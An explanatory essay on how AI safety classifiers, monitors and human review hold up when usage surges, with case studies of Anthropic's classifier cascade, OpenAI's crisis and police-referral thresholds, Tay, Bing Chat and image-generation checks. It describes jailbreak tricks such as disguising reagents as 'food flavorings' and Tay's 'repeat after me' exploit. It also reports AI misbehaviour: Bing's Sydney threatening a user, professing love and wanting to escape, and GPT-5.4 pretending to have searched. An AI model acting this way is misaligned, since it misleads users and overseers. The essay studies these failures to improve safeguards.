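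During a surge, the computing power that such classifiers use would have been the bigger problem. A company with a fixed number of GPUs could serve almost a quarter more messages by switching the classifiers off. There is no sign that Anthropic ever did this, but a company that was turning away paying customers would be tempted to.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less computing, although the first change increased the amount. Attackers had learned to disguise an answer, for instance by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the answer can't recognise this. The researchers therefore replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads both together. Attackers then found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities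 per attempt, but the checks needed 50 percent more computing.

They next put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, at about a third of its cost. The small classifier read all the traffic and passed on roughly 10 percent. It could only pass messages on, not refuse them, so the researchers could set its threshold low and accept many false positives. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier then accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining cost because it had to read everything.

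So the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A language model computes large sets of internal numbers for each token as it writes. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. For one open model, the researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. They also averaged the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe.

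In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to stop the answer. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers ran it in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring queries without affecting the answers. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries.

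| System | Computing cost (original system = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic estimated that the checks added roughly 1 percent to the computing needed for a large model, Claude Opus 4.0, so a company short of GPUs would gain almost nothing by turning them off. A separate classifier can fall behind the model during a surge, but a probe is very unlikely to, because it works on numbers that the model produces anyway.

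The other improvements are less clear-cut. Anthropic described the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as 87 percent lower than the original system's 0.38 percent. But it is only about a third lower than the 0.073 percent rate of the rebuilt version of the original design, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts also does not show that the probe system is safer than the version with two classifiers, which would have been expected to have one or two in the same number of attempts.

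Even so, these figures are encouraging for a company that expects a surge. The 0.05 percent includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than that, a tenth of the rate in the invented example. At ten million queries a day, the system would refuse about 5,000 without a reviewer having to read them first. But the system covers only a narrow group of weapons. A company that ran ten such classifiers for ten kinds of harm, each flagging a different 0.05 percent of traffic, would flag 0.5 percent in total. Scams and threats are also probably harder to recognise than instructions for making nerve gas, because the same words can be innocent.

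A change in what people ask could also increase the compute needed per message. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If a model suddenly became popular with chemistry students, the probe would pass a larger share of the traffic to the second stage. That stage uses almost all of the system's compute, so doubling the share would nearly double the compute per message. The total would still be small, but a company that had bought hardware for exactly 5.5 percent would not have enough.

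Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cascade for some risks, in which a filter that needs little compute picks out dangerous topics before a check that needs more.

### More than a million people a week

ChatGPT has so many users that even rare kinds of conversation happen often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group that overlaps with the first.

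OpenAI would need 1,200 reviewers, each reading 200 conversations a day, five days a week, to read one conversation each week from each of the 1.2 million users, even if its classifier made no mistakes. A real classifier would make many. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people, then among a million people it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy.

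False flags also make the estimate uncertain. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. If its system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 4,000 and nobody corrected for this, half of that 0.05 percent would be false flags. OpenAI did not publish the system's recall or false positive rate, and it warned that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

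For most of these conversations, OpenAI relies on automatic responses instead of reviewers. It trains the model to direct people to helplines, and in September 2025 it said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Sending someone to a reasoning model unnecessarily does little harm, because they get a somewhat slower and more careful answer. If OpenAI sent 1 percent of all messages to a model that used ten times as much computing per message, its total computing would rise by 9 percent, so it could include many people who were not in danger.

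The quality of the automatic answer then matters a great deal. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found that 91 percent of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. Even experts don't always agree on what a good answer is, and clinicians rating the model's mental health responses reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time.

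The 0.15 percent is OpenAI's estimate of how common these conversations are. It came with no figures on how many flags were waiting for review or for how long, so it is not evidence of overload. The case does show how hard it is to set a threshold. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated the severity, and said that it was adjusting its thresholds. Lowering them would catch more of these cases but also interrupt more people who are writing a song or grieving for a friend.

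### Tumbler Ridge

A mistake does much more harm when the response is a call to the police. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, which the company banned in June 2025, and decided against it. Reviewers with a long backlog have at most a few minutes for each case, but OpenAI seems to have had enough staff at this stage to consider the account properly, since about a dozen people discussed it.

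The employees were applying a strict standard. OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", as quoted by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In her letter a few days later, O'Leary used the phrase "credible and imminent planning". A believable plan for an attack in eight months would meet the first version but not the second. It is unclear which version the employees used.

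British Columbia disputes that the threshold was the real problem. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court on September 21, 2026, alleging that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If it is true, the executives' judgement was at fault, and neither a better classifier nor more reviewers would have helped. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, as the province's attorney general told Weichel (*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

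In both versions of events, something other than overload seems to have kept OpenAI from calling the police. Overload might have contributed to the company's failure to notice the attacker's second account, but nothing published suggests this.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and experts on mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting violence. Looser criteria will expose more innocent people to the police. If one in 1,000 users who describe violence in a worrying way would ever attack anyone, OpenAI would have to report all 1,000 to be sure of including that one. Some of the others would be teenagers showing off or people writing fiction, and a visit from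 armed officers can be dangerous.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without one, the public can't tell how much difference the new criteria made. It also can't tell how many referrals were justified, because it doesn't know what the police found. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

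Two referrals a day is a small number for a service of ChatGPT's size, and a modest team could investigate each one carefully. OpenAI sent far more child-safety reports to the US clearinghouse NCMEC: 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Software can match a known abuse image, but a person has to judge whether a threat is serious, so referrals are much harder to scale.

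OpenAI is also adding restrictions that need no reviewer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. These limits can work just as well at ten times the traffic. But historians, journalists and others with good reasons to ask will also get less detail, because OpenAI has decided not to try to tell them apart from potential attackers.

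One case at Anthropic shows how long a referral to the police can take. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the company notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and Anthropic said its process had worked as intended. The delay of more than three days could have come from a weekend backlog or careful deliberation, and the dates alone don't show which.

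## Uses that testing missed: Tay and Bing Chat

A more popular model gives reviewers more to read and attracts people who behave differently from the company's testers. Some talk to it for hours, and others set out to make it misbehave. Microsoft encountered both kinds of user with its chatbots Tay, in 2016, and Bing Chat, in 2023.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a model and see no failure. If the model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

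> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The formula works for any *n* above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a new procedure.

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as 0.03 percent. At one million conversations a day, that upper limit is 300 failures a day, though the real number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need three million test conversations without a failure.

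Much lower failure rates can cause trouble too. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a test of 10,000 without a failure. It will fail about ten times a day at one million daily conversations and 100 times a day at ten million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures the same way, by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation with three definitions, the broadest of which includes gibberish. A company that tests a search engine for wrong answers and dangerous instructions may not think to count a declaration of love as a failure.

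### When the public differs from the testers

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones the public will have. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a test can miss failures. The rule accounts only for the first, scale, which matters because a deployed model answers far more queries than any test contains. The second is distribution shift, meaning that the public's queries are of a different kind and more likely to cause failures.

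Distribution shift can matter much more. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 clean tests were long conversations, while a tenth of the public's million daily conversations are long. The limit for long conversations is then 3/50, or 6 percent, which allows about 6,000 failures a day instead of 300. If the testers held no long conversations, the test sets no limit on how often long conversations fail.

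*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" in a medical study to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the people or programs grading a chatbot's answers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Conversation length can matter as much as the length of a drug trial, because some problems take time to develop.

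Hostile users violate the assumption of random sampling because they search for failures and share what they find. Suppose a prompt reliably makes a model produce racist abuse, but would appear by chance in only one conversation in ten million. Testers will almost certainly miss it, and at a million conversations a day the public would come across it about once every ten days. Once someone posts it online, 5,000 people may try it the same evening.

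A clean record also applies only to the model that produced it, so a company that replaces the model can't simply add the old model's conversations to the new one's total.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Its intended audience was people aged 18 to 24, according to BBC's *Tay*. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay was supposed to get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person.

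Microsoft had reason to be optimistic about Tay. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and Ars Technica counted more than 40 million conversations with it, apparently without a major incident. Fortune reported that XiaoIce had talked with 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots quoted a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job.

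Tay's Twitter account began posting racist and sexist messages within hours. Many of the worst were written by users, who had found that Tay would post whatever they wrote after "repeat after me". Tay generated others itself. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft started deleting tweets, then took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

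That is about 100 tweets a minute. A moderator who makes a thousand decisions in an eight-hour day spends almost 30 seconds on each, so Microsoft would have needed about 50 moderators working at any one time to read every tweet before it appeared. Only one person sees a private chatbot's vile reply unless that person shares it, but Tay replied in public, so anyone on Twitter could read its replies and learn which provocations worked.

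XiaoIce's record shows how badly the rule of three can mislead. Forty million conversations without a major incident would put the upper limit on the risk at about one incident in 13 million conversations. If each of Tay's tweets had carried no more risk than that, the chance of a major incident on its first day would have been below 1 percent. The bots differed in language and perhaps in software, and a tweet is not equivalent to a conversation, but the biggest difference was probably in the users. XiaoIce's users had mostly wanted company, while some of Tay's users wanted to see what they could make it say.

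Microsoft blamed these users. Its first statement, reported in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, described a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised and wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

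This account is plausible but doesn't excuse much. Microsoft had foreseen some trouble, since Tay gave safe, prepared answers about certain sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. But preparing for a list of subjects did little to protect against a command to repeat any sentence. A single tester would have found that weakness by typing "repeat after me" and an insult, without a coordinated attack.

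Popularity therefore exposed this fault but did not cause it. A larger audience was more likely to include someone who would look for such a weakness, and coordination helped the attackers exploit it faster. There is no sign, however, that Tay had more users than Microsoft planned for, and the company had put it on Twitter to reach many people.

Tay's ability to learn complicates this answer. If hostile users taught Tay opinions that it then repeated to other people, they created part of the problem, and more hostile users would have made it worse. It is uncertain how much this happened. It isn't publicly known whether Tay repeated things because of a built-in feature or because it had learned to.

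On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The bot got stuck in a loop, messaging itself several times a second that it was too fast and should take a rest, and the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and never brought it back. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called the debacle a catalysing event for the company (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

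### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft was more cautious with its next famous chatbot. On February 7, 2023, it announced a version of its Bing search engine that could hold a conversation, and opened it as a limited preview with a waitlist (Microsoft, 2023). Silicon Republic, citing Microsoft, reported that millions of people joined the waitlist within days. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, although Microsoft confirmed this only five weeks after the announcement, according to Fortune (2023).

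The waitlist let Microsoft match the number of users to its servers and staff, but it gave the company much less control over what people did once they had access. The preview was also broad, with testers in more than 169 countries, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's blog post about the first week.

Microsoft had built a search tool, and 71 percent of user ratings of its AI answers were a thumbs up. But people also used the chat for "social entertainment", which Microsoft admitted it had not fully envisioned. Some sessions lasted two hours. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended.

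Bing Chat told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. It also threatened people who had published its hidden instructions.

Microsoft suggested two causes. In a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to match the user's tone, so a hostile or emotional conversation could escalate. A short test conversation on a neutral topic would not reveal either problem.

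Microsoft added that most users would never run into the problem because it took a lot of prompting. A company spokesperson told Prakash (2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*) that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If Microsoft counted only the user's messages, a tenth of conversations were long enough for the problem to occur. If it also counted the chatbot's replies, 15 questions would mean about 30 messages, and the share would be smaller, though probably at least 1 percent, since about 1 percent of conversations had 50 messages or more.

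By either figure, long conversations could involve only a small minority of users and still be numerous. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would have between 1,000 and 10,000 long ones. Most would presumably go well, but journalists and curious users were looking for ones that went badly.

On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one answer. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. The session limit was an emergency measure that directly addressed the fault Microsoft had described, without any retraining. The purpose of the daily limit is less obvious, because a fifty-first question is as safe as the first once the context has been cleared.

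The session limit also helped against deliberate attacks. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that users had got around the chatbot's safeguards with a series of carefully chosen prompts, which is hard to do in five prompts. Bing also stopped discussing itself. Many users complained that Microsoft had removed what made the chatbot interesting.

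Microsoft soon loosened the limits:

| Stage | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, February 7 | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Next increase | 10 | 120 |
| Following increase | 15 | 150 |
| Later | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised the session limit to 10 turns and then to 15, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* and *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Raising the limit in steps meant the company could check whether 10 turns were safe before allowing 15, a check it could perhaps have made before the launch. Marketing Dive reported that Microsoft ended the waitlist in May 2023.

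Microsoft's records seem to have worked, since within ten days the company knew how long conversations were and at what length they tended to go wrong, while OpenAI's staff knew much less about ChatGPT's users at the time. Microsoft has not explained whether it noticed the hostile answers itself or learned about them from screenshots users posted. Classifiers built to detect users who break the rules could easily miss a chatbot that insults a user who has done nothing wrong.

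### The complaint from India

Microsoft argued that it could not have found the problem without the public. Its February 21 post, *The new Bing and Edge*, said long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing" and gave this as the reason for a preview. Mollman reported that Scott had told Roose such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

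On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch and a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney became rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, found all the same misbehaviour in this thread as in the new Bing, including arguing and gaslighting.

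Another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or fixed completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, though they closely resemble what Roose and others saw later. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft said the feature was based on earlier models and that what it learned from the testing had helped with the new Bing.

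The complaint doesn't refute Microsoft's argument, taken literally, because the test in India was public and so doesn't show that internal testing would have found the problem. It even supports the company's belief in trying products on real users. But it badly weakens the suggestion that the behaviour came as a surprise in February, because users had already reported it. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called the company's claim about internal testing disingenuous.

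It is unclear whether anyone on the Bing team read the complaint. If nobody did, the public test had no working way to get users' reports to engineers, and more testers would not have helped. If somebody did and the team launched anyway, it made a mistake of judgement. Two forum posts are weak evidence of how common a problem is, but they should have prompted someone to try some long, argumentative conversations.

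If one long session in ten went wrong, 50 two-hour test sessions, or about 100 hours of work, would have had a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. If the rate was one in 100, the chance would have been only 39 percent. Microsoft did not publish the rate, and described the problem as a "handful of cases". Calling it "impossible" to find in testing was still too strong, because testers can talk to a chatbot for two hours as easily as a columnist can. But they would have had to think of trying long conversations, and length is only one of many ways conversations vary.

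The claim that Sydney ran on earlier models has also become harder to assess. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, a later New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that the tests used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. Gupta may have been talking to an older model, but if it was an early version of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, the warning was about almost the same product.

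In either case, the complaint is strong evidence that popularity didn't cause Bing Chat's basic fault, because the same kind of behaviour had appeared in a test that hardly anyone outside India had heard of. The waitlist also supports this, since Microsoft was choosing how many people to admit when the chatbot misbehaved. A smaller preview would have produced fewer bad conversations, but a single two-hour session was enough for a front-page story.

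Fame did make things worse in one respect, because Bing Chat could search the web and read what people were writing about it. On February 9, a user, Marvin von Hagen, posted its hidden instructions on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it thought of him, and it found his tweet and called him a threat to its integrity. Microsoft could have tested how the model reacted to invented criticism, but the articles and tweets users discussed with it did not exist until the product was famous.

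### Predicting rare failures

Researchers now have better ways to estimate how often a model will fail in public. Jones and colleagues developed one for failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. This probability can be above zero even for a prompt the model almost always refuses. They then look at how it rises for the worst prompts as the number of prompts grows.

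In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. The researchers fit such a trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. To measure tiny probabilities without millions of attempts, they mostly calculate how likely the model is to produce one specific harmful text.

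The researchers tested this on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. That is impressive for an event that never occurred in the test, but the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, so the method predicts what happens when more people ask the same kinds of questions.

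*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that the forecast tends to be too low if the public's use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. No method that uses only common inputs can fix this if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones. A thousand polite questions about restaurants and flights might have revealed very little about how Bing Chat would behave in the second hour of an argument.

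OpenAI addresses this by testing with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted how often the new answers broke the rules or deceived the user. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check whether these rates had predicted the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in all.

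When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent, little better than chance. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, although it was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where behaviour did change.

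The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated and real technical environments. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

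This is encouraging for a company that releases successive chatbots to much the same users, but it provides little evidence about a release that attracts new ones. Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, world events and new tools can all change what people ask, and that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

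Microsoft could have tried something similar with its conversations from India, if it had kept them. Replaying the start of an argument like Gupta's would have placed the new model in the middle of a long, hostile exchange that no tester had thought to write. But the method usually regenerates only one answer, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If the new model gradually becomes hostile over 20 turns, replaying a calm conversation with the old model may not show it.

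## Checking images when a generator goes viral

An image generator can harm people who have never used it, because anyone with a photograph of them can ask for an altered version. The company also has more chances to step in than it does with a chatbot, since it can check the text request, any uploaded photograph, the image during and after generation and, if it runs a social network, the public post. When ChatGPT Images became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, OpenAI had checks at most of these points. When xAI's chatbot Grok went viral nine months later, it generated images that undressed real people on request and posted them publicly.

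### From the request to the public post

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), released the day ChatGPT Images launched, describes the checks a picture had to pass. The user's request went first to the chat model, which could refuse to start the image generator. If it did start the generator, separate classifiers examined the request and any uploaded picture, and could still block them. Stopping a request this early saves the most computing, because the generator has not drawn anything yet. But the text alone may not show whether a request is harmful. "Make it look like a day at the beach" is harmless with a picture of a dog, but with a picture of a colleague it may be an attempt to get an image of her undressed.

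OpenAI therefore checked uploaded photographs separately. Software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, compared them with known images of child sexual abuse. After a confirmed match, OpenAI rejected the picture, reported it to NCMEC and banned the account. A Thorn classifier also looked for abuse images not yet in any database. Another classifier, which OpenAI based on one for its video generator Sora, sorted uploads into those showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic pictures of children.

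Judging age from a photograph is hard, so OpenAI tuned this classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases, accepting that it would turn away many adults. In a test of nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97 percent of the children but only 78 percent of the adults, and one in five of the images it labelled "child" did not show one. If users uploaded ten million photographs of children in a week, a classifier that recognises 97 percent of children would still miss 300,000 of them, leaving only the other checks to prevent harmful edits.

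The generator starts with a blurry picture and sharpens it in several passes. According to *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which is based on interviews with two of OpenAI's engineering leaders, safety checks run throughout this process and stop it if the picture breaks the rules. Stopping early frees the GPU for another request, which matters more during a surge, but a blurry picture is presumably harder to judge.

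OpenAI checked the finished picture again before the user saw it, using classifiers for child abuse images and a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to apply the company's content rules to text and pictures. This check has the best evidence because it examines exactly what the user would receive, but it comes after the GPU has done all the computation.

ChatGPT then showed the picture only to the person who had asked for it. If that person posted it on a social network, OpenAI could no longer stop it from spreading. The company attached metadata recording where the picture came from, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an invisible watermark added since. These help people trace a picture but don't prevent anyone from sharing it.

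Some abuse can be recognised only after an image is posted. OpenAI acknowledged that people could use its generator to bully someone in ways that only the victim would understand, and asked people to report such pictures. The social network then has to take them down. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of European politicians, reports that platforms in the United States and the United Kingdom must remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

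### What each check catches

The clearest figures on how these checks work together concern a later version of the generator. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), testers produced 3,112 pictures with prompts designed to break the rules. An automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures did break them. The testers then measured how many of the 685 each check would have caught:

| Check | Caught | Missed |
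|---|---|---|
| Request only | 529 (77.2%) | 156 |
| Image only | 598 (87.3%) | 87 |
| Both | 658 (96.1%) | 27 |

If the two checks made mistakes independently, about 20 forbidden pictures would have gotten past both in this test. The actual number was 27, so each check is somewhat more likely to miss a picture that the other misses. Using both is still far better than using either alone. The request check alone would have let through almost six times as many forbidden pictures.

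In a slower "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing, 6.7 percent of attempts produced forbidden pictures, compared with 22 percent in the ordinary mode. The checks had lower recall in the thinking mode, catching 87.5 percent of those pictures, but the share of attempts that ended safely was about the same, at 99.2 percent against 99.1. A company that tracked only recall would have thought the thinking mode more dangerous.

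Extra checks also turn away more legitimate requests. In the March 2025 tests, some prompts came from outside testers trying to get around the safeguards. On those prompts, letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other checks, reduced forbidden results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. On prompts that OpenAI modelled on real use, it made little difference, with forbidden results falling from 7.1 to 6.8 percent and wrongful refusals rising from 0.4 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI chose these prompts from its safety categories, so the 7 percent rate doesn't apply to ChatGPT pictures in general.

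The checks matter more for some subjects than for others. In tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 88 percent of prompts meant to produce hateful pictures led to a harmless picture without any blocking. Only 10 percent of prompts meant to produce sexual pictures led to a harmless picture, while the checks blocked 89 percent and about 0.5 percent got through. If the checks failed during a surge, the generator would therefore probably release many more sexual pictures than hateful ones.

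All of these figures come from tests, so they don't measure how many forbidden images people request in ordinary use, or how well the checks work when the generator has ten times as many users as planned.

### ChatGPT Images

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images on March 25, 2025. Its engineers had prepared for growth like that of October 2023, when OpenAI added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, told Orosz that the team had felt as ready as it could be after dozens of launches, but this one was "orders of magnitude larger" than anything before it. In the first week, 100 million people signed up and users made 700 million images.

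The number of pictures is probably more reliable than the number of new users. A hundred million sign-ups in a week would average almost 600,000 an hour, which seems high when the busiest hour brought one million and free users could not use the feature for the first two days. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* cites OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying that more than 130 million new and existing users tried the feature. They would have made about five pictures each.

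OpenAI had planned to open the feature to paying subscribers first and to everyone else later the same day. Demand from subscribers alone was so high that OpenAI postponed free access and began a gradual rollout on March 27. Use in India then grew rapidly, as celebrities such as the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar shared pictures of themselves in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

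The engineers added computing power and imposed rate limits. Their rule of thumb was to let the service slow down before letting it become unavailable, but the original design made this difficult. The generator had to finish each picture in one go or lose it, and it could not postpone work from the busiest hours to quieter ones. Over a few days and nights, the team built a second version that queued free users' requests when the load was too high and generated the pictures when machines became available.

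File storage also hit its limits, databases overloaded, and the sign-up and login systems nearly collapsed. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* reports that between March 30 and April 1 many people could not create accounts or log in, and ChatGPT was intermittently unavailable. The company had tested these systems under heavy load, but the surge overwhelmed an important database, and apps that automatically repeated failed requests made the overload worse. OpenAI temporarily restricted traffic from some regions to keep the rest of the service running. Given these problems, Orosz's description of a launch without major outages is somewhat too favorable.

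These accounts describe the servers in detail but contain almost nothing about safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many pictures its checks blocked that week, and it could not have counted the ones they missed without reviewing a sample. It also has not reported that any check failed or fell behind.

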